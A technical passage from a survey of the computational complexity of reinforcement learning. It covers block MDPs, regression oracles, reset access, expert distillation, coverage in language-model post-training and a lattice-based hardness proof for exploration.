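However, the pairs in two-context regression have much more structure than pairs in the general problem, and the independence condition removes the credit-assignment difficulty in the example above. The label is always 0 if x₁ lies outside the halfspace, and is 1 with a fixed probability if x₁ lies inside, regardless of its other details. One-context regression on x₁ can therefore learn whether x₁ lies inside, and the same works for x₂. If the label is almost never 1, a constant predictor is accurate anyway.

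If the label records whether the two hidden bits agree, a single observation can be useless for predicting it. But with weights w and threshold t, the bits agree when (w·x₁ − t)(w·x₂ − t) is positive, ignoring points exactly on the boundary. This product expands to a weighted sum of the coordinates, the products of one coordinate from each observation, and a constant. For observations with 100 coordinates, the problem becomes learning a single halfspace with 101² = 10,201 features. Linear programming solves it if the labels are exact, and the algorithms for randomly flipped labels solve it if every label has the same chance of being wrong.

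The remaining difficulty is uneven noise, where the labels are less reliable for some combinations of hidden bits than for others. This is a case of Massart noise, for which the 2019 halfspace algorithm has too weak a guarantee for regression. Threshold decoders therefore seem less likely to separate the two kinds of regression than the comparison with intersections suggests, although no published proof appears to cover every label function.

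### Rewards and weaker covers

The converse applies only to the strong form of reward-free RL, which requires a policy cover with no multiplicative loss. Two-context regression is also sufficient for easier goals, because a strong cover is also a weak one, and PSDP can use any good cover to find a near-optimal policy for an ordinary reward function. But nobody knows whether two-context regression is necessary for weaker covers or for reward-directed RL, or whether reward-directed RL is computationally easier than reward-free RL.

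Simulated episodes with two steps can't settle this. In two steps, random play reaches every hidden state at least 1/A times as often as the best policy does. This makes random play a weak cover, so Fitted Q-Iteration can use its data to find a near-optimal policy for any reward using only one-context regression. If two-context regression reduced to one of the easier goals in two-step episodes, it would therefore also reduce to one-context regression. The result of Golowich and colleagues makes such a reduction unlikely in general.

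A proof would need episodes whose length grows with the problem, so that random play fails. Rohatgi and Foster see no useful way to simulate such episodes from samples that contain only two observations each. The full noisy-parity separation uses longer episodes, but it relies on a class designed for the purpose, whereas the converse for strong covers holds for every regular class. Rohatgi and Foster also note that aiming only for a weaker cover or a single reward function doesn't seem to allow simpler algorithms.

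## Resets, access to hidden states and good starting policies

An agent with episodic access has to learn from pairs of observations because it practically never sees the same observation twice. With reset access, the agent can return to any observation it has seen and sample as many next observations from there as it needs. Rohatgi and Foster prove that one-context regression is sufficient for reward-free RL in every block MDP when the agent has reset access.

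### Predicting where an observation came from

Their algorithm, PCR, builds policy covers one step at a time, as PCE does. The two algorithms differ in how they decide which observations belong together. Once PCR has covers for steps 1 to h, it finds one for step h + 1 as follows:

1. It reaches step h many times with policies from the cover and stores the observations x₁, …, x_m.
2. For each stored observation xᵢ and each action a, it builds a dataset. It repeatedly picks a stored observation and an action at random, returns to that observation, plays the action and records the next observation x′. The label is 1 if the random choice was xᵢ and a, and 0 otherwise.
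3. It runs one-context regression on each dataset to predict the label from x′ alone.
4. It draws new candidate observations from step h + 1 and puts two of them in the same group if all m·A predictors give them nearly the same outputs. It then uses Policy Search by Dynamic Programming to find a policy that reaches each group.

Let sᵢ be the hidden state of xᵢ and s′ the hidden state of x′. The ideal predictor for xᵢ and a returns

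P(s′ | sᵢ, a) / Σ P(s′ | sⱼ, b),

where the sum runs over all stored observations xⱼ and all actions b. The probability that s′ produces the particular image x′ cancels, so the ideal output depends on x′ only through its hidden state. That is what one-context regression requires.

In two-context regression, the mean label is f(φ*(x₁), φ*(x₂)). If x₁ is fixed, φ*(x₁) is constant, so the mean label depends only on φ*(x₂). The agent doesn't need to know this constant, but it must run a separate regression for each stored observation x₁, using many observations that each come right after that same x₁. When observations never repeat, only resets can supply this data.

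In the bit-addition environment, a single stored observation is enough. The agent repeatedly returns to it, plays 0 or 1 at random, and labels the next observation with the action. Since the first bit is the same after every return, the action determines the next bit. A perfect predictor of the labels has zero error, while a constant one has an error of 1/4. With episodic access, the labels are useless because the first bit changes between episodes.

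The agent generally has to store many observations because it doesn't know which have different hidden states. This means the regressions have to be more accurate. With 100 stored observations and two actions, only one label in 200 is a 1. In the bit-addition environment, the ideal output is then 0.01 for one value of the next bit and 0 for the other. Always predicting 0.005 gives a mean squared error of only 0.000025 relative to the ideal output, so the oracle's error has to be smaller than that before its predictions can be relied on to distinguish the two values.

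Resets also avoid the extra noise in the two-step noisy-parity construction. An agent with episodic access has to add two masked parities to cancel the unknown bit, which reduces the bias of the noise from 0.01 to 0.0002. An agent with resets can return to one observation and always play 0. All the next observations then have the same hidden bit, so their masked parities are ordinary LPN samples with bias 0.01, apart from one unknown constant that the agent can guess. Exhaustive search needs 2,500 times fewer samples at a bias of 0.01 than at 0.0002.

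Rohatgi and Foster describe their theorem as the first proof that resets have a computational benefit. PCR is a general reduction from RL to one-context regression. Golowich and colleagues had ruled out such a reduction for episodic access, under a cryptographic assumption. The class in Golowich and colleagues' proof is itself hard to predict, so comparing the two results doesn't give an example of a class that is easy to predict but tractable for RL only with resets.

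An earlier algorithm, RVFS (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024), also uses resets and works in a much wider range of environments. But its oracle must find a function that nearly agrees with the current value estimate on one dataset and differs from it as much as possible on another. Rohatgi and Foster see no obvious way to do this with one-context regression.

### Threshold decoders with resets

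One-context regression over halfspaces takes polynomial time, so PCR gives a polynomial-time algorithm for reward-free RL in block MDPs whose decoders are linear threshold functions. This result combines two theorems that Rohatgi and Foster prove separately.

A halfspace distinguishes only two hidden states, but that is enough for a combination lock because the agent only has to know whether it is still on the right path. PCR also works if the decoder changes from step to step. Suppose that at each position, some weighted sum of the pixels is above a threshold in every photograph of the right path and below it in every photograph of the dead end. An agent with resets can then learn to open the lock in polynomial time, even if the lock sometimes fails to respond to a correct action.

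With episodic access, the same approach has trouble because the labels for pairs of observations are unevenly noisy. For single observations, the learner can equalize the noise in the two hidden states. Rohatgi and Foster note that this step reduces one-context regression to PAC learning with randomly flipped labels for any class with two hidden states, not just halfspaces. Kearns's conversion makes statistical query algorithms tolerate such labels, which provides many more examples. If a statistical query algorithm learns a two-state class efficiently under every input distribution, RL with resets is also efficient for that class.

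### Why the converse needs exact labels

With episodic access, one-context regression is both easier than RL and necessary for it. For RL with resets, Rohatgi and Foster prove necessity only for noiseless regression, where the hidden state determines the label exactly.

An RL algorithm with resets can return to the same observation, which causes a problem for the reduction from regression to RL. In that reduction, a program shows the agent x, the agent chooses a number a, and the program moves it to the good state with probability 1 − (a − y)². The program has only one label y for each x. Suppose that the mean label is 0.7 and the agent returns to x ten times, choosing 1 each time. In a real block MDP, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.7, so all ten succeed in about 3 per cent of cases. In the simulation, all ten succeed if y = 1 and all ten fail if y = 0, so the agent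 sees ten successes in 70 per cent of cases. The simulated environment is therefore not a block MDP. If the label is exact, the program can reuse it without this problem.

Resets can let an agent average out noise, so the gap may be real. In the parity-guessing environment, an agent with resets can return to the same string and repeat its guess 100 times. It succeeds about 67 times if the guess is right and about 33 times if it is wrong. After doing this for slightly more than n strings, it has nearly exact labels and can find the hidden subset by Gaussian elimination.

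Not every environment with parity decoders becomes easy this way. The agent can return to an observation and repeatedly sample what follows it, but it can't resample what came before it, and PCR relies on labels that depend on what came before. Rohatgi and Foster suggest a problem between the noisy and noiseless versions, in which the learner can request fresh labels for inputs it has already seen. They think this problem is probably necessary for RL with resets but doesn't seem sufficient. They still call one-context regression nearly minimal, because many natural classes are about as easy to learn from noisy labels as from exact ones.

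### Training with visible hidden states

Simulators can reveal hidden states as well as allow resets. For example, a robot might train in a simulated maze that reports the room number along with each image, even though it will have only images when deployed.

Access to hidden states during training removes the gap between supervised learning and reward-directed RL in a block MDP. The agent first ignores the images and learns a good policy for the eight rooms with an algorithm for small state spaces. It then runs this policy, labels each image with its room number, and trains a predictor on the labelled images. If the predictor is wrong on at most 0.1 per cent of the images at each step, at most 2 per cent of 20-step episodes contain a mistake. Because the labels are exact, ordinary PAC learning of Φ is enough, and parity decoders are easy to learn by Gaussian elimination.

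Researchers call the policy that sees the hidden states a privileged expert and the copying step distillation. *To Distill or Decide?* (October 2025) credits Cai and others with a 2024 theorem about environments where the agent can work out the hidden state from its history. Their algorithm sees the hidden states during training and finds a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states, actions, steps and possible observations. If the hidden states aren't visible in training, an agent that needs the last L observations to identify the state can require on the order of Aᴸ samples, where A is the number of actions. With four actions and L = 10, that is about a million samples.

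Cai and others assume that the history always reveals the state. *To Distill or Decide?* relaxes this assumption with the perturbed block MDP, where each observation comes from a normal block MDP with probability 1 − δ and from an arbitrary distribution with probability δ. The maze camera that returns a black frame 1 per cent of the time is an example with δ = 0.01.

In this model, an agent without access to hidden states can do well by remembering its last few images and actions. Its estimate of the hidden state is a list of probabilities. Compared with the estimate from the whole history, the probabilities differ on average by a total of at most

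2√S·(8δ)^(L/2),

if the agent remembers L images. For the maze with black frames, the bound is 0.13 for three images and 0.04 for four. An RL algorithm that uses L images therefore improves as L grows, although its running time is exponential in L.

### When copying the expert fails

Copying works nearly as well as RL if the transitions are deterministic. Suppose the total reward is at most 1 and the copy also sees the last L images. With unlimited data, a copying algorithm called Forward then loses at most a constant times δ, plus

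2H√S·(8δ)^(L/2).

In the maze with 20 steps, the second term is about 0.06 for six images. The first term comes mainly from the early steps, when a single bad image can leave the copy without useful information. Later, the copy can infer its current room from its previous room and the known effect of its move, so a black frame does little harm.

Random transitions can make this memory useless. In the counterexample, the environment moves to a completely random hidden state at every step, so earlier images contain no information about the current state. The expert plays a different action in each state, so a copy that gets a black frame can't know which action the expert would choose. Any copy's behaviour differs from the expert's by at least order δH (up to a constant maximum), however many images the copy remembers.

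An agent that learns from rewards can handle such cases better, because it can learn actions that the expert never uses. Suppose two rooms are equally likely. Going left earns 1 in one room and 0 in the other, going right does the reverse, and waiting earns 0.8 in both. The expert sees which room it is in, so it never waits. When the image is black, a copy of the expert goes left or right and earns 0.5 on average, while an RL agent learns to wait and earns 0.8.

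Copying also fails when the agent has to gather information. If a robot must switch on a lamp to see which door is open, an expert that already knows which one it is walks straight to it, so the expert's behaviour contains no examples of using the lamp.

### Experiments with simulated bodies

*To Distill or Decide?* compares the two approaches on a walker, a dog and a humanoid in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of physics simulations. The expert learned from the true state of the body. The copies received only the last few images, usually three, as did a separate RL agent trained with the same algorithm as the expert. The paper repeats each experiment five times.

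The experiments used two methods to copy the expert. In behaviour cloning, the copy learns only from episodes that the expert played. In DAgger, the copy acts for itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the copy reaches. Without added noise, DAgger got the best results on all three bodies and took less time than RL, even counting the expert's training. Behaviour cloning did about as well as DAgger on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid.

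The researchers then made the transitions random by adding noise to every action, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They gave the agents two, three or four images. On the dog and the humanoid, RL's advantage over DAgger generally grew with the noise. Extra images did not help DAgger but sometimes helped RL, though training then took longer.

These results agree with the theory, but another measurement fits it less well. The researchers compared predictions of the body's state from two to five images with predictions from ten. The gap was largest for the dog, which should make RL with few images difficult, yet RL came closer to the best possible result on the dog than on any other body.

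They also found that the best expert for a task may not be the best one to copy. For a task with noise of 0.2, they trained experts at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Copies of some experts trained with more noise did better than copies of the expert trained at 0.2, by a wide margin on the humanoid and a small one on the dog. This is probably because an expert trained with more noise learns to act similarly in similar states, so its copy loses less when it mistakes one state for another. The effect disappeared when the task had no noise.

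### Starting policies that cover good behaviour

A good starting policy can help even when the agent has no special access to the environment. Language models are the main example. Supervised training on text produces a base model, and developers then use RL to improve its answers. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) treats a whole answer as one action, so each episode has one step.

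Regression is enough for single-step episodes if there are few actions, because the agent can try them all. When each possible answer from a language model is an action, there are too many to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens.

The base model narrows the search if it sometimes produces good answers. Let π₀ be the base model and π* the best policy when the objective includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from π₀. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of

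π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

over all prompts x and answers y. If π* almost always gives an answer that π₀ gives with probability 0.001, C is about 1,000. This is a weaker requirement than κ-coverage in offline RL, because the base model has to cover only the best policy and not every policy.

Coverage determines how much computation the agent needs, but not how many rewards it has to see. Foster and colleagues measure computation by the number of answers drawn from the model, and rewards by the number of answers that a person or program has to grade. They study policies that multiply the base model's probabilities by an exponential function of d features. An earlier method, XPO, needs only about d²/ε² grades regardless of the coverage coefficient C, but nobody knew how to run it efficiently.

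Foster and colleagues prove that coverage is unavoidable for computation. If rewards are at most 1 and d is large enough, any algorithm that grades only a small share of the possible answers must, in the worst case, draw a number of answers of at least the order of

min(C, e^(1/(2β))).

In the proof, one hidden answer earns a high reward, and the base model rarely gives it. The algorithm may sample from any policy in the class, but a policy rarely produces the hidden answer unless its weights are close to the correct ones. The algorithm can either search through the possible weights, which takes time exponential in d, or draw about C answers from the base model. The proof bounds the number of samples and requires no assumption about which computations are hard.

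Their algorithm SpannerSampling shows that coverage is also sufficient in this setting. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model but requests grades only for a pair whose difference in features is unlike those of earlier pairs. With d features, this can happen only a limited number of times, however many pairs it draws. The algorithm then fits the rewards by least squares, ignores predictions in directions where it has too little data, and samples better answers by drawing from the base model and rejecting most of the draws. The number of grades doesn't depend on C, and the running time is polynomial in C, d, 1/β and 1/ε.

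The paper also proves that, under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, an algorithm that explores only with policies from the class, as many training methods do, cannot be efficient in both grades and running time. If the hypothesis is false, this result loses its support, as do the lower bounds for linear value functions that rest on it.

### Coverage of single tokens

The coefficient C can be very large for long answers. If the base model chooses each of 20 tokens correctly with probability 1/2, the coverage of each token is only 2, but the model produces the whole correct answer about once in a million attempts, like random play in a combination lock.

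An algorithm can use resets to exploit this difference. A program can return to any partial answer by giving the same text to the model again, so resets require nothing extra. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that works back from the last token and collects informative partial answers. Its running time depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. However, it assumes that the best policy chooses each token according to a linear function of known features of the partial answer, so the features must distinguish promising partial answers from others.

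*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, any algorithm that receives rewards only for finished answers may need exponentially many rewards to improve significantly on the base model.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that when a model was rewarded only for a specific target behaviour, learning depended sharply on how often the model showed that behaviour at the start. Qwen2-7B, which showed it about 3.5 per cent of the time, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. Its smaller size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B, which is larger than Qwen2-7B, also lacked coverage and failed.

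### Losing coverage during training

Good coverage in the base model is not enough for every training method. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic method behind many RL algorithms for language models. REINFORCE adjusts the model in the direction that increases the average reward fastest. The paper measures coverage by the average number of attempts the model needs to produce a best answer.

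REINFORCE can lower the probability of the best answer while raising the average reward. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.1, B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. REINFORCE changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.73. The score of B rises more than four times as fast as that of A. After one step with a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward has risen to 0.737, but the probability of A has fallen from 0.1 to 0.0994.

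The loss is small here, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which it becomes exponentially large. The base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. To come within ε of the best reward, REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, even if every step follows the exact direction of improvement. Drawing several answers from the base model and keeping the best would solve the problem with a constant number of attempts.

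A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve also lets the best answer become rare. Huang and colleagues instead penalize distance from a recent version of the model and regularly update that version. The penalty can then be strong, because the model only has to improve a little between updates. They call these updates reference resets, which are unrelated to resets that return to an earlier observation.

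If the algorithm solves each round exactly, the gap to the best reward after t rounds is at most

ln C₀ / (ηt),

where C₀ is the coverage of the base model and a larger η means a weaker penalty. With C₀ = 6 and η = 1, 36 rounds bring the gap below 0.05. For models that adjust only the weights on fixed features, with rewards linear in the same features, Huang and colleagues prove that approximate solutions are good enough. The total numbers of samples and training steps are then polynomial in C₀ and 1/ε.

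## When observations carry more than the hidden state

In a block MDP, each observation depends only on the current hidden state. An image of room 5 in the maze therefore contains no trace of how the robot got there. Real images often contain such traces. Rohatgi and Foster show that allowing them can make exploration intractable for a class for which prediction is easy, even if the traces have no effect on later events.

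### Low-rank and generalized block MDPs

In a low-rank MDP of rank d, the transition probabilities have the same form as in a linear MDP,

P(x′ | x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), ν(x′)⟩,

where φ(x, a) and ν(x′) are unknown vectors of length d. In the simplest case, there are d fixed distributions over next observations, and x and a determine the weights with which the environment mixes them. Unlike in a linear MDP, the agent knows only a class of candidates for φ. Some results also assume a known class for ν, while others leave ν completely arbitrary.

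Every block MDP is a low-rank MDP with d = S·A, using one feature for each pair of hidden state and action. The feature for the current pair is 1, and the others are 0.

Rohatgi and Foster define an intermediate model, the generalized block MDP. At each step, a decoder in Φ captures everything about x that matters for the future, so P(x′ | x, a) depends on x only through its hidden state. This probability can depend on x′ in any way, whereas in a block MDP it must equal the probability of the next hidden state times a fixed emission probability.

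Suppose that when the robot enters room 5, a sensor turns on the light with probability 90 per cent if the robot came from room 4, but 10 per cent if it came from room 6. The light goes off before the next move and affects nothing else. The robot can still act optimally by decoding the room and ignoring the light. But the maze is no longer a block MDP, only a generalized one, because images of room 5 now depend on where the robot came from.

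Adding the light to the hidden state would restore the block structure, but Φ would then have to include decoders that recognize the light. The definition also allows traces that are much harder to read, such as an encrypted record in each image of the previous room and action.

### Ratios of transition probabilities

Suppose both moves into room 5 succeed with probability 0.9, and one image accounts for 0.1 per cent of the lit images. The robot sees this image with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.00081 when it comes from room 4, and with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00009 when it comes from room 6. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 9, and for any unlit image it is 1/9. The decoder maps both lit and unlit images to room 5, so the ratio is not a function of the decoder's output. Without the sensor, the emission probabilities would cancel, and the ratio would be 1 for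 every image of room 5.

Rohatgi and Foster call such a ratio a weight function. In a block MDP, weight functions are realizable because they depend on x′ only through its hidden state, and the exploration algorithms rely on this. PCR, the algorithm for reset access, trains predictors to infer from x′ which stored observation and action came before it. If the only two candidates are the moves from rooms 4 and 6, the ideal output for an image of room 5 is 0.9 when the light is on and 0.1 when it is off. The mean label no longer depends on the room alone, so the guarantee of a one-context regression oracle does not apply. Even with perfect predictors, PCR would put lit and unlit images of the same room in different groups. With twenty lights, a single room could split into more than a million groups.

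Predictions about the future are unaffected, because the average of any later quantity depends only on the current image's room and the action. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming and Fitted Q-Iteration use only predictions of this kind. An agent that already has a good policy cover can therefore still find a near-optimal policy with one-context regression, but finding the cover becomes harder.

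### An easy class that is hard to explore

One-context regression over linear threshold functions takes polynomial time, and so does reward-free RL with resets in block MDPs whose decoders belong to this class. But Rohatgi and Foster prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve reward-free RL in generalized block MDPs with the same decoders, even with resets.

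The theorem holds even for environments with only two actions and two hidden states per step. It rules out any efficient algorithm that finds a policy cover half the time, even if the cover may lose a factor polynomial in the horizon. The obstacle is computational, because a slow algorithm can find a cover with α = 1/64 from a number of episodes polynomial in n, the length of an observation.

In the noisy-parity separation, regression was also slow, and it only had to handle inputs that the environments produce. Here regression is fast under every input distribution, but the theorem requires environments outside the block MDP model.

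### Continuous Learning With Errors

In Learning With Errors (LWE), a learner has to find a secret vector from its inner products with random vectors. It sees each product modulo some whole number, with a small error added. The hardness theorem uses a continuous version, where the secret is a random direction w, a vector of length 1 with t coordinates. Each sample consists of a Gaussian random vector y and the number

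z = 2√t · ⟨y, w⟩ + e (modulo 1),

where e is Gaussian noise on a scale of 1/t. Taking a number modulo 1 leaves only its fractional part. With t = 100 and ⟨y, w⟩ = 0.317, for example, the product is 6.34, so z is close to 0.34. The assumption is that no algorithm running in time 2^(t^δ), for a constant δ below 1, can noticeably distinguish such samples from samples in which z is uniformly random.

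Suppose we keep only the samples with z close to 0. For t = 100, ⟨y, w⟩ is then close to a multiple of 0.05, so the vectors y lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to w. The samples with z close to 1/2 lie in layers halfway between these. We call the two distributions D⁺ and D⁻. Anyone who knows w can tell them apart by computing ⟨y, w⟩. Under the assumption, no fast algorithm that lacks w can tell whether its samples come from D⁺ and D⁻ or from ordinary Gaussian noise, D₀, alone.

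The construction also needs a threshold function that separates D⁺ from D⁻. Rohatgi and Foster build on a 2023 proof by Tiegel, which uses a polynomial in ⟨y, w⟩ that is positive on the layers of D⁺ and negative on those of D⁻. For t = 100, the polynomial has to change sign every 0.025. A polynomial of degree 80 can change sign 80 times, which is enough to cover all values of ⟨y, w⟩ from −1 to 1. About 1.2 per cent of samples fall outside this range, where the polynomial can be wrong. The polynomial is a weighted sum of products of the coordinates of y, so if the agent's observation x lists all these products, the polynomial's sign is a linear threshold function of x.

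With t = 100 and degree 80, an observation would contain about 10⁵² products, so the theorem concerns the limit of large n. In the proof, t grows slightly more slowly than (log n)² and the degree slightly more slowly than log n, which keeps the number of products below n.

The proof depends on the few misclassified samples. If a threshold function separated D⁺ from D⁻ perfectly, linear programming could find one from samples of both, and the assumption would be false. In the construction, the misclassified share shrinks as n grows, but more slowly than 1/n, so the data will contain errors if a learner uses the order of n samples generally needed to determine n weights. These errors all come from the tails of the distribution, so they are not random flips. Fitting a halfspace to such data is an agnostic problem, which Tiegel had proved hard under the same assumption.

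### The lock and the hybrid argument

Rohatgi and Foster build a combination lock from these distributions. Each step h has its own secret direction w_h and a correct action. The first observation comes from D₀ and is on the positive side of the first threshold with probability at least 1/2. If the observation at step h is on the positive side and the agent plays the correct action, the next observation comes from D⁺ for w_{h+1}. Otherwise it comes from D⁻ for w_{h+1}.

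An agent that plays the whole combination ends on the positive side with probability at least 1/4. After a wrong action, the agent can return to the positive side only through a misclassified observation, which is very unlikely. A policy that often ends on the positive side must therefore play the whole combination almost as often.

The lock is a generalized block MDP because the next distribution depends only on the current side and the action. It is not a block MDP, because an observation on the negative side occasionally comes from D⁺, so observations with the same hidden state do not have a fixed distribution.

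Resets don't help, because even if the agent returns to an observation and tries both actions many times, no fast algorithm can tell the resulting sets of observations apart. The agent can't construct useful labels either, because any function of the next observation that it can find and compute quickly has nearly the same average after either action.

Rohatgi and Foster use a hybrid argument to show that the agent can't combine small hints from many steps. They turn the lock into pure noise one step at a time and prove that each change has almost no effect on a fast algorithm. In version k, the transitions before step k are the same as in the real lock. From step k on, every new observation comes from D₀, whatever the agent does. Version H is the real lock, and version 1 is pure noise.

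Suppose some fast RL algorithm were noticeably more likely to find the combination in version k + 1 than in version k. A program could use it to break the assumption:

1. The program chooses the combination and the first k directions itself, so it can simulate all transitions before step k.
2. For the transition at step k, it uses the samples it has to identify. If they come from D₀, it has simulated version k. If they come from D⁺ and D⁻ for an unknown direction, it has simulated version k + 1.
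3. It draws all later observations from D₀. These don't depend on earlier observations, so the program never needs the unknown direction.
4. It runs the RL algorithm and tests the resulting policies in n¹⁰ simulated episodes. How often they play the full combination reveals which samples it received.

Under the assumption, each change therefore affects the algorithm's success by at most about n⁻⁵. In version 1, the observations are pure noise and contain no information about the combination. If the combination is 60 randomly chosen actions, the chance that any of a million policies plays it is below one in a trillion. Because the changes affect success so little, an algorithm that fails in version 1 must also fail on the real lock.

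In this construction, an algorithm can search through all directions, rounded to finite precision, in time at most about n^(log n). The theorem therefore rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but not all somewhat slower ones.

### The assumption in late 2026

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2022 that continuous LWE is hard if ordinary LWE is. Ordinary LWE is hard if no fast algorithm can find approximately shortest vectors in every lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The theorem needs a strong form of these assumptions. Because t is roughly (log n)², an algorithm that is polynomial in n takes time exponential in only about √t. A subexponential attack on LWE could therefore undermine the theorem even if it were useless against real encryption.

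The quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not affect the hardness theorem, which rests on unstructured LWE and concerns classical RL algorithms. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which would be fast enough to threaten the theorem, but it applies only to structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes encryption more efficient. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who saw the results in advance, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on either kind.

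Two days later, the US National Security Agency asked operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency was referring to separate weaknesses, and that as of 5 December there was no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use.

An August draft claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would also have threatened LWE. That claim has apparently been refuted, according to a note to the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*.

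*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a classical attack derived by ChatGPT. The attack applies mainly to structured LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones, and it depends on a theorem from other recent preprints. In the most favourable cases, it takes time exponential in about n/√(log n), where n is the length of the secret. Even if the attack worked on continuous LWE, it would be much too slow to contradict the assumption at the strength the proof needs.

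### An actor-critic algorithm for low-rank MDPs

*Breaking the Computational Barrier* presents an algorithm for low-rank MDPs that uses only supervised learning oracles, which seems to contradict the hardness theorem. The algorithm, Opt-AC, assumes that the agent knows the reward function and a finite class Θ of complete models of the environment. Each model specifies both φ and ν. Opt-AC repeats the following steps:

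1. It picks a model in Θ under which the data collected so far are about as likely as possible.
2. It adds a bonus to the reward for observations and actions whose learned features are rare in the data.
3. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, a "critic" estimates the value of each action by regression on episodes simulated in the learned model, and an "actor" then chooses the action with the highest estimate.
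4. It runs H − 1 new episodes in the real environment. Each follows the new policy up to a different step and then takes two random actions.

The final policy is a random choice among the policies from all rounds. With high probability, its value is within ε of the best possible after a number of episodes of order

H⁵ · d³ · A² · log(|Θ|/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. This is better than the previous best bound by a factor of d, but it is still very large. For the maze with 20 steps, four actions and 32 features, ε = 1 and a logarithm of 100 give about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ episodes.

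The third step resembles Policy Search by Dynamic Programming inside the learned model. Several earlier algorithms instead relied on an oracle for the optimal values in that model. The paper shows how to compute these values by regression too, but in its analysis the errors can grow by a factor of A·C at every step, where A is the number of actions and C measures how well the simulated data cover later states. With four actions, C = 2 and 20 steps, the regression error would have to be about 10⁻³⁶. When the critic evaluates a policy already fixed for the later steps, the errors add up rather than multiply. The paper notes that these are the best known reductions and don't prove that planning must be harder.

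Opt-AC has its own coverage condition. Its simulated episodes must start from a distribution that covers what the best policy would see in each learned model, again up to a factor C. C does not affect the number of real episodes, but the regressions must be accurate to about (ε/(4CAH²))², which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the maze when C = 1,000. The paper calls the condition mild and suggests a uniform distribution when the state space is compact. A uniform distribution can be a very poor choice for images. If there are N possible images and the best policy sees a particular one with probability p, then C is at least pN, and N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for images with 10,000 black or white pixels.

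### Experiments on control tasks

The paper tests a practical variant of Opt-AC on six simulated control tasks and compares it with SAC, a widely used RL algorithm. The variant bases its value estimates on features from a neural network that predicts the next state. The table shows the mean final reward and standard deviation over four runs for five of the tasks. On the sixth, balancing an inverted pendulum, all three methods did equally well.

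| Task | SAC | Variant without bonus | Variant with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,081 ± 465 | 2,701 ± 663 | 1,910 ± 422 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,994 ± 99 | 6,152 ± 657 | 6,454 ± 479 |
| Hopper | 1,316 ± 740 | 1,449 ± 598 | 1,431 ± 538 |
| Reacher | −4.81 ± 0.19 | −5.75 ± 0.85 | −3.86 ± 0.18 |
| Pendulum | 156 ± 3 | 153 ± 4 | 153 ± 3 |

The learned features seem to help on HalfCheetah, and the bonus seems to help on Reacher. The paper also lists Ant as a task where the bonus improves results, but the version with the bonus had the lowest mean of the three versions on that task. The other differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

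These experiments provide little evidence about the theorem. The variant updates its policy with SAC's rule instead of the backward pass that the paper analyses. The tasks also reward progress at almost every step, so they don't require the kind of exploration that a combination lock does.

### Why both results hold

The two results differ because they assume different oracles. The type of access doesn't explain the difference, since Opt-AC needs only episodic access and the hardness theorem holds even with resets.

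A one-context regression oracle predicts a single number and needs to succeed only when the mean of that number depends on the hidden state alone. The oracle for Opt-AC must come close to the lowest possible loss for any class of predictors, data distribution and simple loss function. To fit a model, it minimizes the average of −log P(x′ | x, a), so it must predict the distribution of the whole next observation.

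Suppose Opt-AC runs on the hard combination locks, with Θ containing every lock in the family and the secret directions rounded to finite precision. Each lock has rank 4, and log |Θ| is small enough that Opt-AC needs only polynomially many episodes. After its first round, the agent has next observations from D⁺ and D⁻ for the secret direction w₂, and the oracle has to find a model under which they are likely. One can then tell whether the samples are noise by checking whether fresh samples are more likely under that model or under D₀. Computing even this first fit to real data efficiently would therefore break the hardness assumption. Opt-AC still counts as oracle-efficient because that definition excludes the oracle's running time.

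Once the oracle has chosen a model, the features are known and each remaining regression is a least-squares problem with d features. With a horizon of 20, each round needs one model fit and at most 190 of these regressions. The paper counts the model fit as one supervised learning call, but in the locks all the difficulty is in that call.

Rohatgi and Foster assume a known class only for the decoders and leave ν arbitrary, so the agent may be unable to write down the likelihood. Their locks would be hard even without this obstacle, because the hardness assumption already allows an algorithm to know the form of D⁺ and D⁻ and lack only the secret directions.

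Whether Opt-AC reduces RL to supervised learning therefore depends on whether fitting a probability model of observations counts as supervised learning. The training data are easy to obtain, because each episode records which observation came next. But the model also has to predict details that don't matter for acting. In the maze with the sensor, it has to learn how the light depends on the robot's previous room. If the images contain encrypted records, it has to model those too.

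### Min-max and agnostic oracles

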